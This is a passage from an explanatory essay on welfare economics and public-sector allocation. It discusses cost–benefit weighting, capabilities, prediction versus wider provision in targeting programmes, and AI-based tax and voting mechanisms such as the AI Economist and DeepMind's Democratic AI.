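An agency can also change the total by leaving a benefit unpriced. On 12 January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its analysis of a rule on gas-burning turbines. In it, the agency said it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, which contribute to asthma, heart and lung disease and early death (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). It had previously priced the deaths and illnesses that a rule would prevent (Jacobo, *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution*, 2026).

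The EPA's reason was that its earlier figures gave "a false sense of precision". In a passage quoted by the newspaper The Republic, it also complained that it had published specific estimates without ranges. It will keep counting emissions, and may assign money values again once it trusts its modelling.

When the value of health benefits is uncertain, publishing a range, as the British manual recommends for benefits without a market price, is better than publishing no value. With no value, the total includes the costs in dollars but counts the health benefits as zero. An agency that can't settle on a figure could still work out how large the benefits would have to be for the rule to be worthwhile, and judge whether benefits that large are likely.

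The value placed on health can be large enough to reverse a result. In September 2026 the EPA repealed greenhouse-gas standards for power plants that would also have reduced ordinary air pollution. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published that November, estimates that the lost health benefits are worth more than double what the EPA expects the repeal to save. Including them turns the repeal's saving into a loss, even before counting any damage from climate change. This estimate is uncertain too, but the repeal would still show a loss unless the estimate were more than double the true figure.

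### The case for leaving distribution to taxes

The best-known defence of the unweighted test comes from Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two American scholars of law and economics. They argued in 1994 that legal rules should aim at efficiency and that governments should redistribute through taxes and benefits. In the example, the project would cost the woman £60 and be worth £100 to the man. If the government approves it and moves £80 from him to her through the tax system, both are £20 better off than if it refuses.

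Kaplow and Shavell argue that redistributing through rules other than taxes also discourages work, so the disincentive from higher taxes is not a reason to prefer weights. If officials consistently choose projects that favour people on low incomes, a person whose pay rises benefits less from their choices, just as she would lose money to a tax. Weights then discourage work as much as a tax that redistributes the same amount, and society also forgoes £40 each time it refuses a project like this one.

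Hicks made a different defence in 1941, arguing that if a society consistently chose efficient projects, the gains and losses would fall on different people each time, and nearly everyone would probably be better off in the long run. Suppose each project gives one person £100 and costs another £60, and a coin toss decides who gains and who loses. Someone who takes part in 100 such projects gains £2,000 on average and has less than a one per cent chance of losing money overall.

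Both defences depend on conditions that often fail. Kaplow and Shavell compare refusing a project with approving it and changing the tax system. But an official who approves a road usually has no power over taxes, so the choice may be between refusing the road and approving it without compensation. In the example, refusing it is then better for total welfare. Governments do sometimes pay compensation. Canada sent households a regular rebate from its carbon charge on fuel until it ended the charge in 2025. But David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that in American regions exposed to competition from Chinese imports, extra government benefits replaced only a small part of lost earnings.

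The tax system also responds poorly to losses that don't show up in income, such as noise or a longer walk to a clinic. Kaplow and Shavell could reply that a government should improve its taxes and benefits, since weights in road appraisal are a clumsy way to help the poor. That is a good argument for a finance ministry, but it doesn't help a transport official who has to decide this year.

Hicks's argument works only if something like the coin toss decides who wins and who loses. At these stakes, anyone who loses more than five projects in every eight falls further behind on average as the projects continue. When officials measure benefits by willingness to pay, poorer people are likely to lose repeatedly, as the tenants would in every round of home-care visits. Zachary Liscow, a legal scholar, argued in 2018 that efficient rules tend to favour the rich for this reason, and that taxes generally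 do not make up the difference.

### Wealth, rights and capabilities

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a more basic objection in his 1980 essay *Is Wealth a Value?* In his example, Derek owns a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without compensation. Measured by what people would pay, society is now a dollar richer. But Derek is poor and sick, the book is one of his few comforts, and he would sell it only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and will probably never read it. Dworkin denied that the transfer improves society in any respect, even one outweighed by the injustice. Economists who treat money as a rough measure of welfare can accept this, since the measure plainly fails in Derek's case, but they then have to show that it works in the cases where they use it.

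The tyrant also violates Derek's property rights. Income weights could correct the sum in this case, but they could not express that objection, because a right protects its holder even when someone else would gain more welfare than he loses. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that rights can conflict even with the Pareto test. In his example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and two people, Prude and Lewd, have these preferences:

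| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

If Prude and Lewd may each decide what to read, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't. Both would prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd, so that change would be a Pareto improvement. No outcome respects both men's freedom to choose and also passes the Pareto test. They could sign a contract that obliges Prude to read the book, but someone would then have to check that he was reading it.

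Sen also argued that income and satisfaction are the wrong things to measure. He thought the measure should be a person's capabilities, meaning what she is really able to do and be, such as getting around, being well fed or taking part in public life. A wheelchair user may need far more money than her neighbour to get to work. The British weights adjust for the number of adults and children in a household but not for this kind of difference in need, so they could give the neighbour priority if she earned slightly less.

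### What counts as welfare

Replacing money with welfare therefore still requires a definition of welfare. Kasy describes the usual approach in economics, in which utility is both what people maximise when they choose and what is good for them. On this view, a person's welfare is the satisfaction of her preferences, and her choices are evidence of it. A second view equates welfare with happiness or satisfaction with life. On a third, welfare depends on what people have, such as Rawls's "primary goods" (which include income, rights and the social bases of self-respect), or on what they can do, which Sen calls their capabilities.

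British officials already use two of these views. They measure preferences by willingness to pay, and their manual also allows analysts to estimate how unemployment or nearby green space affects the life satisfaction people report in surveys, on a scale from 0 to 10. A one-point rise for one person for one year is a "WELLBY", and the Treasury publishes a value for it in pounds. The two methods can give different results. Surveys find that people without work are less satisfied than their lower income alone would explain, and counting only lost wages would leave out that extra loss.

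Adaptive preferences are a hard case for both methods, because people who have little often learn to want less. Sen cited a survey of Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen saw no reason to think that the widows were healthier, given how badly Indian women fared in food and medical care, and concluded that they had come to expect less.

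Suppose that one of the council's applicants, Mrs Lane, hasn't left her flat for three years and has stopped expecting company. She would pay only £5 for a visit and rates her life at 8 out of 10, so the council would put her near the bottom of its list if it went by preferences or reported satisfaction. It would put her near the top if it asked what applicants are able to do, because she can't reach a shop or see a friend.

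Adaptation is not always a mistake, so the case for capabilities is less clear than it looks. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported in 1999 that over half of the people with serious or moderate disabilities whom they interviewed rated their quality of life as good or excellent, which surprises many people without disabilities. Some had found new purposes and closer friendships. Officials who dismissed these answers as adaptation would be telling disabled people that their lives were worse than they thought.

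One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether a person would keep her view if she had good information and real alternatives. The council could arrange a month of visits for Mrs Lane, then ask her again. If she still preferred her own company, the council would have strong reason to believe her. But governments can rarely offer such trials to everyone, and a month may be too short to undo years of low expectations.

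The capabilities view is also difficult to apply, because someone has to decide which capabilities count and how much. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has proposed a list of ten, while Sen prefers to leave the list to public discussion. The council can't work out from either approach alone how to weigh Mrs Lane's company against Mr Hall's health. It could choose weights in other ways, such as by holding a vote or studying past taxes, but it would still have to specify what the weights apply to.

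### Whether economists can stay neutral

An economist might try to avoid value judgements by reporting only which policies pass which test. Mongin, in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, compares four positions on whether this is possible. The strongest version of neutrality holds that economists should never make value judgements in their professional work. Gunnar Myrdal held that facts and values cannot be separated anywhere in economics. A moderate position, common in welfare economics, allows value judgements if they are few, easy to spot and separable from the rest of the analysis. Mongin defends a fourth position, that many economic statements are purely factual, but value judgements are neither few nor easy to spot, and some cannot be separated from the facts even in principle.

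The Pareto test shows how the moderate position is supposed to work. An economist can report as a fact that everyone prefers one allocation to another, and state separately the value judgement that the preferred allocation is therefore better for society. Few people dispute that judgement in ordinary cases, though Sen's example of the two readers shows that it isn't trivial.

Some words describe and evaluate in ways that are hard to separate. Mongin asks whether it is a value judgement to say that people with less than $5 a day are in poverty, and expects economists to disagree. The statement sets an income threshold, but "poverty" also implies that something is wrong. Similarly, an economist who calls the £100 project "efficient" may mean only that the man could compensate the woman, while a minister may take it as advice to go ahead.

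The British rule that analysts show weighted and unweighted totals together partly addresses this problem, because ministers can see that the answer depends on how much a pound counts. But both totals rest on many of the same earlier decisions. An analyst who measured Mrs Lane's gain by her £5 offer would use that figure in both, and even a weight of four would raise it only to £20, half the unweighted amount a villager would pay for the same visit.

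## Better targeting compared with wider provision

A government that has settled on a measure of welfare can raise the total by choosing recipients more carefully or by helping more people. Predictive systems help with the choice of recipients, and their advocates usually treat the number of places as fixed.

Kleinberg and his co-authors made the case for better targeting in 2015. They used the term "prediction policy problems" for decisions that, in their view, need only a good forecast. One of their examples was hip and knee replacement for older Americans. Patients go through months of pain and recovery before they benefit, so the operation does little for someone who will die within the year. If surgeons could predict who those patients were and operate on others instead, the same number of operations would do more good. The argument works for any fixed budget, provided the forecast identifies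 the people who would gain most and not merely those at highest risk.

### The prediction–access ratio

Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, drops the assumption that the budget is fixed. The prediction–access ratio is

gain in welfare from serving more people ÷ gain in welfare from better prediction

If the ratio is 2, the extra places do twice as much good as the better forecast, so they are the better purchase if they cost less than twice as much.

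Suppose a city has 10,000 job seekers and 100 places on a course. The course adds 10 days of work a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days between people. In Perdomo's model these effects follow a bell curve, and the places go to the people with the highest predicted effect. The average gain per place is then

μ + γσk

where μ is the average effect, σ is the standard deviation and γ is the correlation between predicted and actual effects. The share of the variation that the forecast explains is γ². The factor k depends on how selective the city can be. It is 2.67 when one person in a hundred gets a place and 2.42 when two do.

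| | Places | γ | Days gained per place | Total days gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0.3 | 18.0 | 1,800 |
| Twice the places | 200 | 0.3 | 17.3 | 3,450 |
| Better forecast | 100 | 0.6 | 26.0 | 2,600 |
| Perfect forecast | 100 | 1.0 | 36.7 | 3,670 |

Doubling γ raises the share of variation explained from 9 to 36 per cent and adds 800 days. Doubling the places adds 1,650 days, about 2.1 times as many. Even a perfect forecast, which nobody has for outcomes like these, would add only slightly more than doubling the places.

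Perdomo shows that, for small equal steps and leaving aside the average effect, the ratio of the gain from expansion to the gain from better forecasting is roughly γ/α, where α is the share of people who get a place. At the city's starting point the ratio is 0.3/0.01, or 30, but much of this apparent advantage for expansion comes from the choice of units. Adding 0.01 to α doubles the programme, while adding 0.01 to γ improves the forecast by only about a thirtieth. When we compare a doubling of each, as in the table, expansion still brings the larger gain, mainly because every extra place brings the average gain of 10 days whoever gets it. Under Perdomo's rule, the decision then depends on what each step costs.

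The result applies to help that benefits most people, such as vaccines or tutoring, and not to treatments that harm many recipients. It also assumes that the city can predict the effect of the course, which few agencies can do. Improving forecasts may take time, cost money and reduce privacy. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) uses simulations with 10,000 people to show that waiting one more period for better forecasts can lower total welfare when inequality is high.

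Many agencies want to find the people who will end up worst off, even if others would gain more from help. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) studied this goal in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, using German records on about 274,500 job seekers. Their model explained 15 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed out of work, which is typical for social outcomes. About 15 per cent of cases lasted more than a year. An office that interviewed the tenth of job seekers with the longest predicted unemployment would find 28 per cent of these cases, and one that interviewed a quarter would find 56 per cent. To find three-quarters of them, it would have to interview about 40 per cent of job seekers.

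Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a "first and last-mile effort". Better prediction helps most when an office has no useful forecast, or when the forecast is nearly perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need. Most agencies are in between, and they can usually find more people by adding a percentage point of capacity than by explaining an extra percentage point of variation. A decision tree four questions deep, which fits on one sheet of paper, reduced the share of cases found by only 1 to 8 per cent. Austria's agency built 96 models for a similar task. The German analysis assumes that interviewing someone who turns out not to need help does no harm.

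### Aid to individuals and aid to whole schools

An agency can also avoid individual forecasts by helping everyone in the neediest schools or neighbourhoods. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares the two approaches in a model where prediction uses up part of the budget. In the model, help raises each person's welfare by a fixed amount up to a maximum, so help for people near the maximum is partly wasted.

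Suppose tutoring costs £100 a pupil, every school has 100 pupils, and predicting perfectly which pupils need tutoring costs £4,000. Pupils who don't need tutoring gain nothing from it.

| Budget | Schools it covers | Share of their pupils in need | Pupils in need reached through whole schools | Pupils in need reached individually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 2 | 90% | 180 | 160 |
| £60,000 | 6 | 70% | 420 | 560 |

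Whole-school aid does better when the share of places it wastes is smaller than the share of the budget that prediction would use. With the small budget, it wastes 10 per cent of places, while prediction would use 20 per cent of the budget. With the large budget, the figures are 30 and 7 per cent, because the money also goes to less needy schools and the cost of prediction stays the same. If 40 per cent of pupils in every school needed help, whole-school aid with the small budget would reach only 80 of them, and individual aid would do much better. Aid to whole units therefore tends to do better when budgets are small and inequality between units is high.

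Shirali and colleagues applied the model to household incomes in eight school districts around Los Angeles. They assumed that prediction took a fifth of the budget and that the money covered half the districts. Aid to whole districts did better than individual aid there and in New York State, but worse in Utah, where inequality between districts was about a quarter of New York's.

These comparisons favour whole-district aid by assuming that local staff can identify and exclude the best-off 30 per cent of pupils almost without error. That also requires predictions about individual pupils, which teachers make at no charge. Without this help from teachers, the districts would have to be more unequal for the result to hold.

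Individual aid also reveals something about the people who get it, since neighbours can infer that someone receiving a poverty benefit is poor. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* extends the model with formal limits on how much an allocation can disclose about any one person. The limits made little difference to which approach was more efficient. Whole-unit aid still did better when budgets were small, data were expensive, inequality was high and individual welfare was hard to predict.

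### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System that gave schools a score for each middle-school pupil, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil to predict whether they would finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) checked its scores for about 215,000 pupils.

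The scores ranked pupils well overall. About 97 per cent of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate risk and fewer than 70 per cent of those labelled high risk. The ranking was less reliable for comparing pupils from different groups. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80 per cent, the predicted chance was around 35 per cent for White pupils and nearly 60 per cent for non-White pupils. A school that helped the pupils with the highest predicted risk first would have reached these White pupils before the non-White pupils, although one purpose of the system was to help disadvantaged groups.

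To see whether a high-risk label helped pupils, Perdomo and colleagues compared those just on either side of the cut-off, who were otherwise much alike. They estimated that the label raised the graduation rate by about 5 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the label may have had no effect. The department told schools to look at high-risk pupils first but did not prescribe what to do for them, and nobody systematically recorded what help they got. It is therefore unclear whether these pupils got extra help that didn't work or got no extra help at all.

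Perdomo and colleagues also ask whether the state needed individual scores. Facts about schools and districts, such as their size, budget and average income, predicted dropout almost as well as the full set of data. Within a single school, a pupil's test scores, race and other recorded features were only weakly related to graduation. Five schools produced a tenth of the state's dropouts. The researchers conclude that choosing pupils by their school and district would have raised graduation at least as much as choosing them by individual score. A list of schools may also be easier to act on, since the state could use it to direct spending and training towards them, as The Markup (2023) suggested.

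This conclusion comes from a calculation on past records, not from a trial of school-based help. The calculation assumes that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. The conclusion also depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are, and the study warns against applying it to very different places such as New York City.

### Strict ranking and weighted shares

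However an agency measures need, it still has to share out places between people with more and less of it. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two common rules. Under strict ranking, everyone in the top category gets a place before anyone in the next. If the places run out partway through a category, each of its members has the same chance:

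places left ÷ people in the category

Under weighted shares, every category gets a fixed share of the places. With B places, a category of n people whose share is w gives each member a chance of

w × B ÷ n

up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose 600 people need housing, half of them long-term residents and half newcomers. No newcomer is in the urgent category, perhaps because the assessment relies on medical records that newcomers lack.

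| | Urgent | High need | Moderate need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 100 | 200 |

The weighted rule gives the three categories 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the places. As the budget shrinks, the two rules produce these results:

| Places | Strict ranking: residents and newcomers housed | Ratio | Weighted shares: residents and newcomers housed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
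| 200 | 150 and 50 | 3 | 143 and 57 | 2.5 |
| 120 | 110 and 10 | 11 | 86 and 34 | 2.5 |
| 102 | 101 and 1 | 101 | 73 and 29 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100 and 0 | No finite value | 72 and 28 | 2.5 |

Under strict ranking, each cut comes out of the high-need category. Residents keep their 100 urgent places while the newcomers' total falls towards zero, so the ratio of residents' places to newcomers' rises without limit. Under weighted shares, a cut reduces every category in the same proportion, so the ratio does not change.

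The difference in percentage points, however, is constant under strict ranking, with the residents' chance of a home 33 points higher than the newcomers' in every row. An official who monitored only that gap would see no change while the newcomers lost their last remaining place.

The ratio can grow without limit only because the urgent category contains no newcomers. If 10 of its 100 members were newcomers, the ratio would rise to 9 and stay there however small the budget became. Moon and Guha's own example shows a much smaller disparity. It uses shelter data from a large North American city, where families rank above single adults and refugees are more likely to be in families. With housing for 5 per cent of people in shelters, refugees would have a 26 per cent higher chance of a home than non-refugees under strict ranking, and a 13 per cent higher chance under weighted shares. Moon and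 Guha argue that people who are waiting may feel the ratio more than the gap. This is plausible, but they did not survey anyone to check.

Weighted shares have a drawback that the ratio does not show. With 100 places, strict ranking houses all 100 urgent cases, while weighted shares house only 50 of them. If the categories are accurate, that is a large loss to accept for more equal chances between residents and newcomers. If newcomers are missing from the urgent category only because their files contain too little information, strict ranking turns away people whose need is just as great. The agency would do better to correct the assessment than to rely on either rule.

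### Choices made before any optimiser runs

Software that ranks applicants takes the number of places, the list of eligible people and the form of the help as given. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, treat such settings as decisions too. A planner has to choose what data to collect, how many people to serve, how much each person gets and what counts as success. For each combination of these choices, they calculate the welfare that the best possible ranking would produce.

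One of their cases is a simulated cash programme based on a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. Assessing a household's poverty costs $13, and each payment is $100 a year, both adjusted for local prices. The programme starts with data on 20 per cent of households and pays 5 per cent. The typical register of such data in low- and middle-income countries covers only 21 per cent of households, and software cannot rank the rest individually.

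If success is measured by the number of poor households paid, the starting mix is about right, and a growing budget should go to both payments and surveys. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then switched to a welfare measure in which extra money matters more to poorer households. Under that measure, the programme should pay fewer households and survey more, and much of any initial budget should go on data. So scarcity does not always favour wider provision, although the prediction–access ratio might suggest that it does.

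The advice changes because the simple count treats a household on $1 a day the same as one just under the $3 poverty line. The second measure uses an exponent of 3, so a small gain counts 27 times as much for a household on $1 a day as for one on $3, which makes finding the very poorest much more valuable. With the British government's exponent of 1.3, the gain would count only about four times as much, which might weaken the case for more surveys.

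The size of the payment also matters, and the best size depends on the budget. When the programme has data on a fifth of households, a small budget does the most good if it funds large payments to a few people, while a large budget does the most good if it funds smaller payments to many. Programmes can also choose whether to pay households or whole villages, but the Ethiopian simulation does not include that choice.

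### Where individual targeting did better

Togo's government combined the two approaches in 2020, when it sent emergency cash to poor people during the pandemic. It had no register of household incomes, and its last census dated from 2011. With the charity GiveDirectly and a team of researchers, it first selected the country's 100 poorest cantons, which are small districts. A model that the researchers had trained on surveys of what people consumed then estimated from phone records which subscribers there were poorest, and the programme paid them through their phones.

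Emily Aiken and her co-authors reported in 2022 that this method left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than the purely geographic options the government had considered. It left out 9 to 35 per cent more than methods based on a full register of households would have, but Togo had no such register and could not have built one in time.

Prediction was favoured by the fact that phone companies already held the data, so the forecast cost little per person covered. Poverty also varied within the poorest cantons, which geographic targeting alone could not detect. But relying on phones made the programme hard to reach for people without one, who may be among the poorest.

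Individual targeting also has an advantage when the problem is rare. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) replies to Shirali and colleagues with the case of eviction in the United States, where most of the effort spent on outreach to everyone in an area can be wasted. Suppose one household in twenty faces eviction in the worst-affected neighbourhood. If aid went to the whole neighbourhood, 95 per cent of the budget would go to households not at risk, so a perfect forecast would be worth buying even if it cost nine-tenths of the budget.

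## Setting welfare weights by choice, by vote or from past policy

The advice for the Ethiopian cash programme depended on how much more a gain counts for the very poorest than for someone near the poverty line. To set this weight, a government can choose it directly, let people vote or bid on it, or infer it from its own past decisions.

### How weights change the best policy

In its general form, a social welfare function is F(V₁, V₂, …, Vₙ), where V₁ is the first person's welfare and F turns the whole list into one number. The most common version is a weighted sum:

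W = ω₁V₁ + ω₂V₂ + … + ωₙVₙ

Each ω is a welfare weight. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling them all doubles every total and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Suppose the council has a grant that will pay for either a bus to the villages or a day centre in the town. There are as many tenants in the town as there are villagers. The bus would raise each tenant's welfare by 2 points and each villager's by 6. The day centre would raise each tenant's welfare by 5 points and each villager's by 1.

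| Weight on a tenant (villager = 1) | Bus | Day centre | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | Bus |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | Day centre |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | Day centre |

The best policy changes when a tenant's gain counts five-thirds as much as a villager's. Using another form of F can also change the result. If tenants start at 3 points and villagers at 6, the worst-off group ends at 5 with the bus and 7 with the day centre, so a council that cared only about the worst off would build the centre.

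### Who chooses the objective

*No Data in the Void* (Kasy, 2019) separates the objective of such a decision from the available options, the evidence and the assumptions used to interpret it. The weights belong to the objective, where value judgements enter. The options are the bus and the day centre. The evidence concerns how much each option would do for each group, and interpreting it requires assumptions about how the data relate to the world.

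Kasy uses the minimum wage to show what evidence can do. Economists were confident that raising it would reduce employment until many studies found no such effect at the levels seen in the United States in recent decades. Those studies could not show how to weigh a cleaner's higher pay against her employer's lower profit. Kasy is more critical of how economists judged the American tax credit for low-paid workers, which the government expanded in the 1990s. They called it a success partly because more people took jobs, but Kasy argues that counting extra work as a benefit in itself assumes that poor people with jobs deserve more help than poor people without them.

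If governments consider only policies with evidence from randomised trials, they will also leave out the larger ones. Researchers can run a trial of bed nets or deworming pills, but not of a country's industrial policy.

In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy argues that the people a system affects should have democratic control over its objective, and over the data and computers needed to pursue it. Kasy also argues that appeals to engineers' ethics will achieve little because private companies mainly maximise profit, whereas unions, journalists, courts and regulators can change what is profitable.

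Public ownership alone would not achieve this. Austria's employment service was a public body, yet its managers and the government set the goal of its job-seeker model. It is also hard to say who should take part. Kasy asks whether a social welfare function should include foreigners, future generations and animals, and the last two cannot vote.

### A simulated tax-setter

The most direct method is for designers to write the weights into the target. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) did this for income tax in a small simulated economy. Four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses. Building a house earns a worker 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Each worker is a neural network that learns by trial and error to maximise its own welfare, which rises with its after-tax coins and falls with effort. Less skilled workers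 learned to sell materials, and the most skilled learned to buy them and build houses.

Another network sets the tax rate for each of seven income bands at the start of each of ten simulated years, and every worker receives an equal share of the revenue. The network's inputs include the workers' coins and trades but not their skills. Training is unstable because each tax change alters which behaviour benefits the workers most, and their response alters which tax is best. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers first without taxes, and then with highly random ones, before the tax-setting network began to optimise.

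One of its two targets was equality multiplied by productivity:

[1 − Gini × N/(N − 1)] × total income

N is the number of workers. The Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same income, and at its highest, when one worker has everything, the bracket is zero. The formula looks like a neutral compromise with no weights in it, but multiplying it out gives a weighted sum of incomes. With four workers it equals

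2 × poorest + 4/3 × second poorest + 2/3 × second richest + 0 × richest

Giving the richest worker an extra coin doesn't change the score, because the fall in equality exactly cancels the rise in total income. The target also omits effort, so a tax that led everyone to work much harder for slightly more income would raise the score. The other target adds up the workers' welfare, which effort reduces, and weights each worker by 1 divided by their income.

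Zheng and colleagues compared the learned taxes with the economist Emmanuel Saez's 2001 formula, which calculates the best rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the learned taxes matched it. In the grid economy, they scored higher than the formula on equality times productivity, by 12 per cent with four workers and 8.6 per cent with ten. On the other target, the gains were 8 and 2 per cent respectively.

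The formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher rate on the best builder led that worker to buy less wood and stone, which reduced the incomes of the poorest gatherers. The workers also learned to move income between years to lower their tax bills.

The ranking of the older tax systems also depended on the target. Saez's formula always scored higher than a simplified version of the American federal income tax on the weighted sum of welfare, but the American system often did better on equality times productivity.

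Zheng and colleagues warn that their results are not ready for use in real policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on the welfare function and on which responses the simulation leaves out. For instance, the simulated workers cannot emigrate or hide their coins.

In 2025 Seth Karten and colleagues built a successor, the *LLM Economist*, in which language models play workers with backgrounds drawn from American census data, and another language model proposes the taxes. They reported that the proposed taxes produced higher total welfare than Saez's formula. These workers are more varied, but Shapira and colleagues found with bargaining games that language models can be poor guides to what people do over many rounds.

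### A tax system that works as intended

Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagine a government using this kind of system on its real taxpayers. They assume broad political agreement on reducing economic inequality, though they admit this is unrealistic. Policymakers decide in advance how to measure inequality, which taxes and exemptions the system may change, and which data it may use. The system then tries out policies on the population, measures how people respond and keeps adjusting. Mökander and Schroeder also assume that the system works, because they want to find the problems that better engineering would not remove.

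One problem is that the target excludes values that compete with equality, such as people's freedom to use their own resources as they choose. A system that only minimised inequality would give a perfect score to a country where everyone was equally destitute. Mökander and Schroeder suggest preventing this with a constraint, such as Rawls's principle of making the worst-off people as well off as possible. But constraints, like the care team's safety checks, protect only the values somebody has thought of.

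Another problem is that many people see tax as a contribution they owe to their fellow citizens, while the system treats them as a source of revenue whose behaviour it can learn. This could matter even to a government that cared only about revenue. Mökander and Schroeder cite research by Sven Steinmo and John D'Attoma which found that people tend to obey the law more where rules are clear, coherent and consistently applied. Fewer arbitrary exemptions would help make tax rules more like this, but repeatedly changing the tax schedule as an experiment would not.

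The hardest problem is that the system may change what people want. Voters set the goal at the start, but a system that learns how to make people accept more redistribution also influences which goals they vote for later. Governments already shape attitudes through schools and public campaigns, so influence alone is not a decisive objection. But this system is rewarded for changing people's minds whenever that raises its score, and a more capable system would be better at it.

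Mökander and Schroeder also see a benefit in that a government would have to state its goal precisely, which would open it to debate. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit target to a vague one, if people can understand the target. For example, the formula for equality times productivity gives the richest worker's income a weight of zero, but someone could read the formula without noticing this.

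### A rule trained on votes

Instead of setting the weights themselves, designers can ask people to vote on the results. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of this at the AI company DeepMind, using an online game for four players. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same number, between 2 and 10. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players.

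If the rule divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin she puts in, so she does better by keeping her coins and sharing in what the others give. Koster and colleagues compared this rule with two others. The table shows the payouts when the rich player gives 5 of her 10 coins and the other players, who have 2 coins each, give everything.

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each other player receives |
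|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins given | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The third rule rewards poorer players for giving a large share of their few coins. But the rich player gives 5 coins and gets 2.5 back, so she has little reason to contribute, and without her coins the fund is small.

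Testing every possible rule on people would have been too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had contributed and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played ten rounds under that rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money.

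The trained rule won 66.2 per cent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8 per cent against the libertarian one and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. It resembled the liberal egalitarian rule, except that it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees and paid them £2 for every vote they won, but 63.3 per cent of voters preferred the trained rule. When the starting coins were most unequal, however, the trained rule received 47.4 per cent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is too close to half to show which rule voters preferred.

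A majority vote also doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses. A rule that gave three players one extra coin each and took ten from the fourth would win by three votes to one, although the group would be seven coins poorer. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest adding protection for minorities to the target, though someone would again have to choose how much. They consider the danger less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one.

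The rich player in the game could also defend herself by withholding her coins. Koster and colleagues trained another rule on simulated players who maximised their own winnings. When players started with unequal coins, this rule paid mainly the three poorer ones. When real people played under it, the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone was worse off. Overall, 57.2 per cent of voters preferred the original rule.

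A minority with nothing to withhold cannot defend itself this way. Every player in the game can give half of her coins, so the rule can treat anyone who gives less as a free rider. It would treat someone too ill to work the same way. The voters never had to consider such a person, and they were online participants from Britain and the United States, so their votes are weak evidence of what a whole society would accept. When people vote on three or more rules, majority preferences can also run in a circle, with each rule losing to another.

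### Bidding for accurate predictions

An auction is one way to measure how much people care. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, start from the fact that a predictive system usually can't be right about everyone. They treat a correct prediction, such as a diagnosis or a piece of career advice, as a scarce good. If a correct prediction is worth vᵢ to person i, the system should make this total as small as possible:

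v₁e₁ + v₂e₂ + … + vₙeₙ

where eᵢ is 1 if the prediction about person i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Ordinary training for accuracy gives every v the same value.

If the developer just asked people how much they value a correct prediction, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. In the auction, a person who gets a correct prediction pays the lowest bid that would still have secured it, which is nothing if a bid of zero would have been enough. People who bid more than a correct prediction is worth to them risk overpaying, and people who bid less risk losing one they would have paid for, so the best strategy is to bid honestly.

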